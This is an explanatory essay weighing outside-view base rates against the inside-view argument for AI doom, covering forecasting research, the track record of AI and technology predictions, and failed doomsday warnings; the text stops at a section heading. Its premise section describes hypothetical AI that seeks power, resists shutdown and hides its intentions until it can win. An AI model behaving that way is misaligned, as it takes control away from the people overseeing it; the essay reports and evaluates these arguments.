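# The Outside View on AI Doom and the Social Costs of Extreme AI Risk Beliefs

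## What are the outside view and the inside view, and what is the argument for AI doom?

AI doom is the informal name for the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. The worry is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who discuss it often state a "P(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These numbers vary enormously, partly because people use different time periods and definitions, and partly because they reason differently. Some look at the record of earlier predictions about machines and the end of the world, and usually arrive at a low number. Others reason from how advanced AI would work, and often arrive at a much higher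 one. Psychologists named these two ways of forecasting long before anyone applied them to AI.

### The textbook that took eight years

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a small team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. According to his account in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from one of his books, the team had met every Friday for about a year and had produced an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

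Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox knew of quite a few, and said about 40 percent of them had never finished. The ones he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox put it a little below average. Fox had just given an estimate in line with everyone else's, without thinking to use the history he knew. The team talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

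The two-year estimates came from the inside view, which means judging a case by reasoning through its details and causes. The team extrapolated from how long the early chapters had taken and how many remained. Fox's answer about other teams came from the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar past cases turned out, without analyzing the details of the case at hand. Those past cases are the reference class, here the curriculum teams Fox could remember. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, here a 40 percent rate of failure.

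Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point. Someone guessing the height of a New York woman, knowing nothing else about her, should guess the average for women in the city, and should guess higher after learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Kahneman doesn't count his own story as evidence for the method, because Fox was working from memory and he thinks it was surely a fluke that the forecast landed so close. The general case for the outside view is only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and can reveal that an inside estimate is far off.

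### Where the idea came from

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had worked out the idea before the terms existed. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency that became a journal paper in 1979, distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes outcomes in similar cases, such as how novels sell. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, their term for underestimating how long a project will take despite knowing that earlier ones ran late.

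Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten such things must go right, and each independently has a 95 percent chance, all ten go right only about 60 percent of the time. A planner who considers them one by one sees ten small risks and misses the roughly 40 percent chance that at least one thing goes wrong.

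Kahneman and Tversky wanted experts to keep their hunches but move them toward the average of the reference class, by an amount that depends on how well such hunches have predicted outcomes before. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and the expert's hunches score 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

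Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information to draw on, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. They also granted that a forecaster who follows their procedure will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet observed. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), which recommends the outside view for most projects, makes the same concession. Kahneman and Tversky's answer was that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. That answer is sufficient for book sales but less satisfying for extinction, because a false alarm and a missed catastrophe do different amounts of harm. However, that difference affects how people should respond to a probability, not how high the probability is.

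Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) introduced the names "inside view" and "outside view", and traced overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view and to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. Dan Lovallo, in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, recalls coining the terms with Kahneman around that time, but Kahneman credits himself and Tversky. The 1993 paper also tells the curriculum story, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length. According to the paper, everyone in the room was trained in the logic of forecasting and nobody disputed that Fox's statistics applied to them, but they stopped discussing the forecast.

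### What happens when people use their own history

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, began with 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7 percent finished by the date they predicted. When asked to suppose that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, and slightly more than half missed even their own worst-case date. The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted a later date generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77.

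In a later experiment in the same paper, the researchers tried to correct this optimism. They gave 123 students a computer assignment of about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and randomly split them into three groups. The control group only predicted when they would finish. The second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, which was typically about a day before. The third group also recalled this, then had to work out what date it implied for the new assignment and describe how they might end up finishing that late.

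| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past made no reliable difference by itself, but applying it to the forecast removed the bias. The students who applied their history were still wrong by about as much as everyone else (last column), but their errors fell about equally in both directions. The outside view corrected the average forecast without distinguishing quick students from slow ones. The outside view can also be biased. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to forecast for other people, the observers made more use of past experience and erred the opposite way, overestimating how long the work would take.

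None of this applies directly to AI, because the students were too optimistic about their own work, whereas someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone is not planning a project. The arithmetic still applies, though. A catastrophe that requires several things to happen won't occur if any one of them doesn't. Any plan to make superintelligence safe also depends on several things happening, and because it is a project with deadlines, run by people who believe in it, they may be too optimistic about it, as the students were.

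### The argument for doom

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the bluntest version of the argument for AI doom. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a more guarded version and assigns a probability to each step. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review this kind of argument as the "Problem of Power-Seeking". The core argument they share is as follows.

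1. AI developers will build superintelligence, because it is physically possible and the rewards are large.
2. The system will pursue long-term goals, making plans and working around obstacles.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended, because training does not reliably give a system particular goals.
4. It will therefore seek resources and power and resist shutdown, since these help with almost any goal, and this will bring it into conflict with people.
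5. It will win that conflict, and humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of the five probabilities. Someone who gives each premise 80 percent ends up at about 33 percent. Versions of the argument differ in the AI capabilities they require. Carlsmith's version requires systems that can plan, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They don't have to be better than humans at everything.

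The outside view applies most readily to whether anyone will build such a machine, because there is a long history of technologies that people forecast and then did or did not build. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that uses base rates of technological development to estimate when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human mental abilities) will arrive. The model generally gives later dates than models built on the details of AI, but its central estimates still range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending on what the modeller counts as a trial and how fast research inputs grow.

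The premise about long-term goals has some evidence behind it, since companies already build and sell AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. MIRI argues that completing long, complicated tasks despite repeated setbacks is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it still finds ways around its opponent's moves. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, finds this step badly underdefended. Many people who disagree with the book expect future AI to be a much better version of ChatGPT that is superb at answering questions and has no other aims.

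The standard analogy for unintended goals is evolution, in which natural selection favored reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that no engineer paused evolution to run tests and make corrections. Chatbots have behaved in ways their makers did not want, which shows that training can miss its target, but not that it would miss by enough to make a superintelligence kill people.

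There is even less evidence about the conflict and its outcome, because humanity has never faced anything more capable than itself. Proponents point to what humans did to other species, or to a modern army facing cavalry from 1825. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formally sets out the objection that people would pass several checkpoints on the way and could step in at each. These checkpoints are deciding whether to build the system, handing over resources, automating the whole economy, allowing access to weapons, and keeping the ability to shut it down. The objection shows that people would have chances to stop, but not that they would take them. MIRI expects a hostile system to hide its intentions until it can win, and expects reckless developers to continue when careful ones halt.

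So the last three premises, as applied to superintelligence, rest on causal reasoning that no past case directly tests. MIRI argues that no safe test is possible. A system with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance, so its good behavior proves little, and developers would have to get alignment (making a system's goals match what people intend) right on the first critical try. If so, decades of well-behaved AI would be weak evidence of safety. Kraus, however, sees no clear reason in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to expect a sharp line between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be fatal. Without such a line, each generation of systems is a partial test of the next. Much of the disagreement between outside-view and inside-view forecasters of AI is about whether the line exists.

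### Putting a base rate and an argument together

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to use both. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, one chance for the claim against ninety-nine chances against it. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 warnings of catastrophe from a new technology comes true, and that 80 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones survive experts' attempts to refute them. If a new warning survives, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The odds that the warning is true rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 3.9 percent, so the catastrophe is still unlikely.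 Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 99. If true and false warnings survived equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

The starting point matters just as much. With a base rate of 1 in 10, the same evidence moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 percent. It is also easy to count evidence twice. If the 1-in-100 figure already covered only warnings that had survived expert scrutiny, multiplying by 4 for surviving it would be a mistake. A base rate is also not necessarily the right prior. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished base-rate data, which are facts about outcomes in similar cases, from a Bayesian prior, which is the probability a person held before seeing the new evidence.

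### Being wrong and being costly

Critics of AI doom often conflate two claims, as the web developer Maciej Cegłowski did in a 2016 talk on superintelligence. The first is that predictions of this kind are usually false, and the second is that believing them harms people or makes them look bad. If the first claim is right, it lowers the prior odds of doom used in Bayes' rule. The second can be right without changing those odds, just as a diagnosis of fatal illness can be accurate even if learning of it makes the patient lose sleep, work and friends.

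The review in The Argument shows how easily a discussion shifts from public opinion about AI to the danger itself. It describes a feud between Yudkowsky, who wants a ban on building superintelligence and thinks the public would back one, and safety researchers who think extreme positions drive people away. The reviewer admits to not knowing who is right about public opinion, and keeps returning to who is right about the danger.

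The consequences of holding a belief can bear on whether it is true, but only through some further fact. If false beliefs isolated their holders more often than true ones do, then isolation would have a likelihood ratio below 1 and would be slight evidence against the belief. And if voicing a fear of AI damages researchers' standing, some who are afraid will keep quiet, and a survey of experts' public statements will understate how many of them share the fear.

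## How often have predictions of transformative technology been wrong?

The first premise of the doom argument is a forecast that somebody will build superintelligence. People have made similar forecasts since the early days of computing. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, dates the line to 1965. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, "within the twentieth century". Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Luke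 Muehlhauser found the original sources of these three forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization. The Archive also lists a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010".

All four dates have passed. But four famous failures are a poor sample, because people remember and repeat the forecasts that look silliest.

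### The database of AI predictions

Two researchers at MIRI searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) took a median date for human-level AI from each of these 95 and compared them. The results, summarized in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), are roughly what one would expect if people were guessing. Even without the dates beyond 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years, and they did not converge over time. In more than a third, the date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern as those still open.

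Both papers also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, which Armstrong and Sotala accept. The analysis treated a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" as if it recorded whether the person was an expert, so Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the data. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8 percent more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers the figures were 27 and 23 percent, and for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, 13 and 50 percent. These percentages come from very small samples. The specialists may have predicted earlier dates because they knew more,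 or because people who already thought the goal was close were more likely to work on it.

The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in an edited version of the database came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's social network overlapped with two of these groups. People from another network might have found forecasts with quite different dates.

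### How much did the field promise?

Muehlhauser also doubts the common story that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within a couple of decades. He says the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and thinks later writers exaggerate it. Simon, whose line sounds like a forecast of human-level AI, wrote in the same passage that he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that need face-to-face contact.

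The most extreme quotation of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The Archive's list still includes the quotation as a failed prediction, without mentioning the denial.

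A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. About 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50, which meant after 2022. Some well-known scientists had been cautious even earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Most early papers on AI gave no timeline, and Muehlhauser suspects that optimists had more reason than skeptics to publish one.

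The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The database search found only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior scientists warned colleagues against overpromising. The evidence supports the claim that several of the field's most prominent founders were far too optimistic for about fifteen years, which is a narrower criticism than the usual one.

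### Who looked reliable at the time

Armstrong and colleagues also studied individual forecasts and asked how credible each would have seemed at the time. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, said that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The group that wrote it included Shannon and Minsky, had experience building programs and computers, and had divided the problem into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the forecast would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, even though it turned out to be wildly wrong.

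The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, took an outside view of the field in a combative 1965 report. He described a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He was right about the next few decades, largely for the reasons he gave, but wrong about the longer term. He suggested that digital computers were near their limits and that nobody could do anything directly toward building intelligent ones. Digital computers now hold conversations and prove theorems.

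Kurzweil's predictions are easier to score, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge as many as they chose, counting anything that came true by 2011. Of 531 judgments, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. These are percentages of judgments, not of predictions, and one volunteer made about a third of the judgments, so the share of predictions that came true could be different. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned put his correct predictions at 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

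Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives" made a different kind of prediction, about how advanced AI would behave. He argued that even a machine built only to play chess would try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues think it nearly certain that an AI could develop such drives. The claim that AIs very probably would develop them needs further assumptions, such as that the benefits of pursuing one goal with perfect consistency would outweigh the risk of losing other things the AI values. Many people, after all, pass up power and money. Omohundro's prediction is a version of the doom argument's fourth premise, and checking whether past forecasts got their dates right can't test it.

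### Long-range forecasts of other technologies

Forecasts of technology in general offer a larger sample. The studies below used very different rules for what counts as right.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright, 2002 | 100 innovations for the year 2000, published in 1967 | Eight experts' average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Technology events with predicted dates | Event came within 30% of the forecast's time span, either side of the date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
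| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | 81 military technologies for about 2020, published 1991–2000 | Experts agreed that a working version existed, with partial credit | "Quite high" |
| Mullins, 2018 | 423 forecasts at least 10 years ahead, in technology, energy, economics and other areas | Same 30% rule | Better than uninformed guessing |

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30 percent rule to forecasts from government, industry and think-tank reports. Under this rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 is right if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. She found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Unlike Fye and colleagues, she found no loss of accuracy at longer range, though all the forecasts she studied were for at least ten years ahead.

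Kott and Perconti (2018), who also report the figures from Fye and colleagues, used a much easier test in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world by the deadline. A tested prototype was enough, and a technology that had arrived fifteen years early counted as a success. Fye and colleagues instead measured how close each technology came to its predicted date. That difference alone could account for much of the gap between "quite high" and 14 percent.

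The best-known forecasts in the table come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate the book's list of 100 innovations. The panel rated widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) notes that Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95 percent of the list to come true, about twice the share that did, and that nobody knows how well other experts of 1967 would have done on the same list. Mullins drew on the same book, so her results and Albright's are not fully independent.

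According to Kott and Perconti's summary of Albright, about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) makes a similar point about the Hudson Institute's work. Anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. Berkeley Lab, describing a 2002 review, reports that many of the major studies of the previous 50 years also overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000.

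AI depends on computing, the field where long-range forecasts did best, which seems to count in favor of AI forecasts. That support seems limited, because forecasters have predicted hardware fairly well but have done much worse at predicting how much hardware a given ability needs. The growth in computing power that Moravec extrapolated did continue, for example, but the humanlike abilities he predicted for 2010 did not arrive with it.

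### Is the record of futurists fine?

In his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky tested a common objection to long-run arguments about AI, that nobody can say anything useful about events decades away. He looked at predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories and not for having predicted well. Arb Research, a firm he hired, searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions at least 30 years ahead and scored each one. The last column here recalculates Karnofsky's figures with ambiguous cases and near misses counted as failures.

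| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks this record is respectable for casual guesses about a distant future. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they were able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He argues that modern forecasts of AI, which involve far more work, deserve serious attention even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

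Other scorers can judge similar material to be a dismal record, mostly because they apply different rules. A strict scorer counts near misses as misses and excludes statements too vague to be false. Many of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the same writer's average time span, but an undated forecast is hard to judge as late. A strict scorer also gives little credit for safe predictions. Karnofsky found many of Heinlein's correct predictions either hard to interpret or obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. Of the predictions Arb rated as difficult, Heinlein got 1 of 18 right and Asimov got 10 of 28, with 7 of Asimov's others ambiguous.

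The track record also depends on whose predictions are counted. Professional futurists often sell one large idea, such as exponential progress in everything, and when the idea fails, many of their predictions fail together. Karnofsky reports that a later scoring of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 rated 52 percent false, and that false and weakly false ratings together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. He still places Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Someone who wants to know whether 2019 looked as Kurzweil had described it could fairly call the same record poor.

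Individual scores are also open to dispute. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's LessWrong essay objected that Arb had marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 statement that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after Heinlein wrote. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score the predictions in one Asimov article, and its scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Ten is a tiny sample, but three disagreements are enough to make small differences between hit rates meaningless.

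Neither verdict is very informative without a baseline. A 45 percent hit rate is excellent for events that informed people gave a 5 percent chance and terrible for events they considered almost certain. For AI, Karnofsky's weaker conclusion is better supported than his title. The record doesn't justify ignoring a long-range forecast, or believing one because its author is thoughtful.

### When experts said "never" or "not yet"

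Forecasters have also underestimated new technology, sometimes just before it arrived. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wrights flew that December. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago.

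These stories are as selective as Simon's and Minsky's, but they do show that an expert can be very close to a breakthrough and not see it coming. *Futurism's Track Record* reports a broader impression, based on many old predictions but no systematic count, that educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically possible, and that futurists judged this better but often expected it too soon. If so, past skeptics and enthusiasts made different mistakes, and siding with the skeptics doesn't guarantee accuracy.

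Armstrong and colleagues offer a reason why forecasts err in both directions. Forecasters can often predict when steady effort will produce an advance, but nobody knows when an advance that needs a new idea will come. Their 2014 example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since the nineteenth century.

### What gets into the record

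The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels each entry either "falsified" or "open". It has no label for predictions that came true, so its failure rate among settled predictions is 100 percent by design. Such a list can show that confident experts have been wrong, but not how often.

Vague forecasts cause a different distortion. Researchers usually have to drop them, which removes forecasts that could never have been proved wrong. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts. Kott and Perconti excluded vague statements and also rewrote conditional ones, so a forecast that something might exist if research went well became a claim that it would exist. Such rewriting makes forecasters look more confident than they were.

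Lists of failures also tend to mix wrong dates with wrong outcomes. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Human hibernation, from Kahn and Wiener's list, hasn't happened. Albright's panel rated the two cases separately, as "Not Yet" and "Oops", but a simple hit rate counts both as misses. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the Archive marks this as falsified because 2023 has passed. Under the 30 percent rule, Vinge would still be right if those means existed by 2032.

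Failed forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are weak evidence that it never will. Suppose someone builds it in 2035. Every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, just as it would have if nobody ever built it. Because those failures are about equally probable in either case, the likelihood ratio between "in 2035" and "never" is close to 1. The failures are still good evidence against trusting the next confident date.

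### How large is the usual error?

Figures from Fye and colleagues imply that about six in seven technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead miss their date by more than 30 percent of the forecast's time span. Kott and Perconti cite a project that did much better. Its ten-year forecasts of when technologies would come into wide use were off by an average of one to three years.

Mullins found that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which gives no general reason to push every date back. But she measured this by comparing the predicted date with the date of the event, which is impossible for events that still haven't happened. Leaving those events out would hide some of the most overoptimistic forecasts.

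Forecasts of human-level AI have clearly tended to be too early. Simon predicted it within twenty years, and sixty-six have passed. In 1962, Good guessed that machines would be designing their own successors by 1978, sixteen years later, but four times that long has now passed. These are famous failures, so a factor of three or four can't be treated as the average, which no one can calculate until human-level AI arrives. Still, the record supports moving a confident date later and widening its uncertainty to decades, unless the forecaster has better evidence than the founders had. This correction applies only to the arrival date. None of these studies scored a forecast of what superintelligence would do to people, and predictions of catastrophe have a separate record.

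## What does the record of failed doomsday warnings show?

People have warned for about a century that technology was about to destroy civilization, and so far it has not. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, uses this record to argue for skepticism in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when politicians and writers came to expect the next war to destroy civilization. Later generations feared nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming, and now many people fear AI.

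Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a common course. Researchers first describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then write vivid scenarios in which it happens within a decade or two. These scenarios rest on looser assumptions, which the careful researchers identify as such. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenarios without that caveat. After twenty or thirty years with no catastrophe, most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is always to infer that a catastrophe will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

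If he is right, modern societies produce popular, expert-endorsed warnings of doom whether or not the danger is real. The existence of such a warning would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so an outsider could learn almost nothing about the danger from the fact that famous scientists fear AI. The outsider would have to examine their reasons, as Landau-Taylor recommends. He also accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, which people began to notice after 1918.

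In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) compares AI forecasts with *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book on overpopulation, and with World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. He argues that in each case people extended an exponential curve until it reached disaster, and that their numbers made a guess look objective. AI forecasters have got a lot right, but Recht says their scenarios collect what engineers and executives say they want to build, with trillions of dollars behind them. He therefore calls the scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". That is a good reason not to treat early hits as proof of forecasting skill. However, unlike the famines Ehrlich predicted, superintelligence is something people are spending heavily to bring about, which makes the doom argument's first premise, that somebody will build it, more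 plausible.

### What the two famous books predicted

Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes Ehrlich's prediction, in his prologue, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but no such rise came. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites the economist Stephen Devereux's count of four to five million deaths from starvation in that decade, most of them due to war. The share of people who were hungry fell from about one in four when the book appeared to about one in ten half a century later, although the population had more than doubled.

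Ehrlich later said that he had offered scenarios, and the book did describe them as possibilities. But in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. An admiring obituary, *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away*, correctly points out that famines have affected hundreds of millions of people in recent decades, but Ehrlich had predicted hundreds of millions of deaths. His prediction also can't be defended by arguing that better seeds, fertilizer and irrigation averted the disaster, because he had said that no crash program could work.

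The alarm also did harm. According to Smithsonian magazine, statements like Ehrlich's added to the fear that led international organizations to fund population control in poor countries. Many Indian states made sterilization a condition for getting water, ration cards or medical care, and doctors sterilized more than eight million people in 1975 alone. Ehrlich supported sterilization campaigns but did not call for brutality.

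*The Limits to Growth* is harder to score. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. Part of the book estimated how long known reserves of fuels and metals would last. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year, they will last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. The book also repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves.

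| Resource | Years left at 1970 use | Years left if use kept growing | Same, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

The dates implied by even the fivefold figures for gold, petroleum and copper have now passed, and companies still extract all three. Prospectors found more, and use grew more slowly than the table assumed. The researchers had warned that real availability would depend on prices, technology and substitutes, so the table did not predict when supplies would run out, but it made the danger look much closer than it was.

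The book's main argument came from World3, which simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in human behavior, industry uses up the easily available resources and spends more and more of its capital extracting the rest. Investment then falls behind wear and tear, industry collapses, farming loses its fertilizer and machinery, and the population falls. When the researchers doubled the model's starting resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

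*The Limits to Growth* says that none of these runs "is a prediction" and that their exact timing means little. But it concludes that, without major change, growth will stop within a century (by 2072), most probably in a sudden and uncontrollable decline. Recht can fairly criticize the method, but it is too early to call the main conclusion a failure.

Nor can anyone call it a success, though some researchers have found that the model fits the data well. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) found that growth stops within about a decade in both of the best-fitting scenarios, but only one of them is a collapse. *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model to match about fifty years of data, and the adjusted model still collapses, with industrial output peaking at about now. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that actual output is growing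 more slowly but has not yet started to fall. The fit is weak evidence of a coming collapse because the scenarios follow similar paths until growth ends. Until then, a good match is about as likely if the world is going to level off gently as if it is going to collapse.

### Why a predicted disaster doesn't happen

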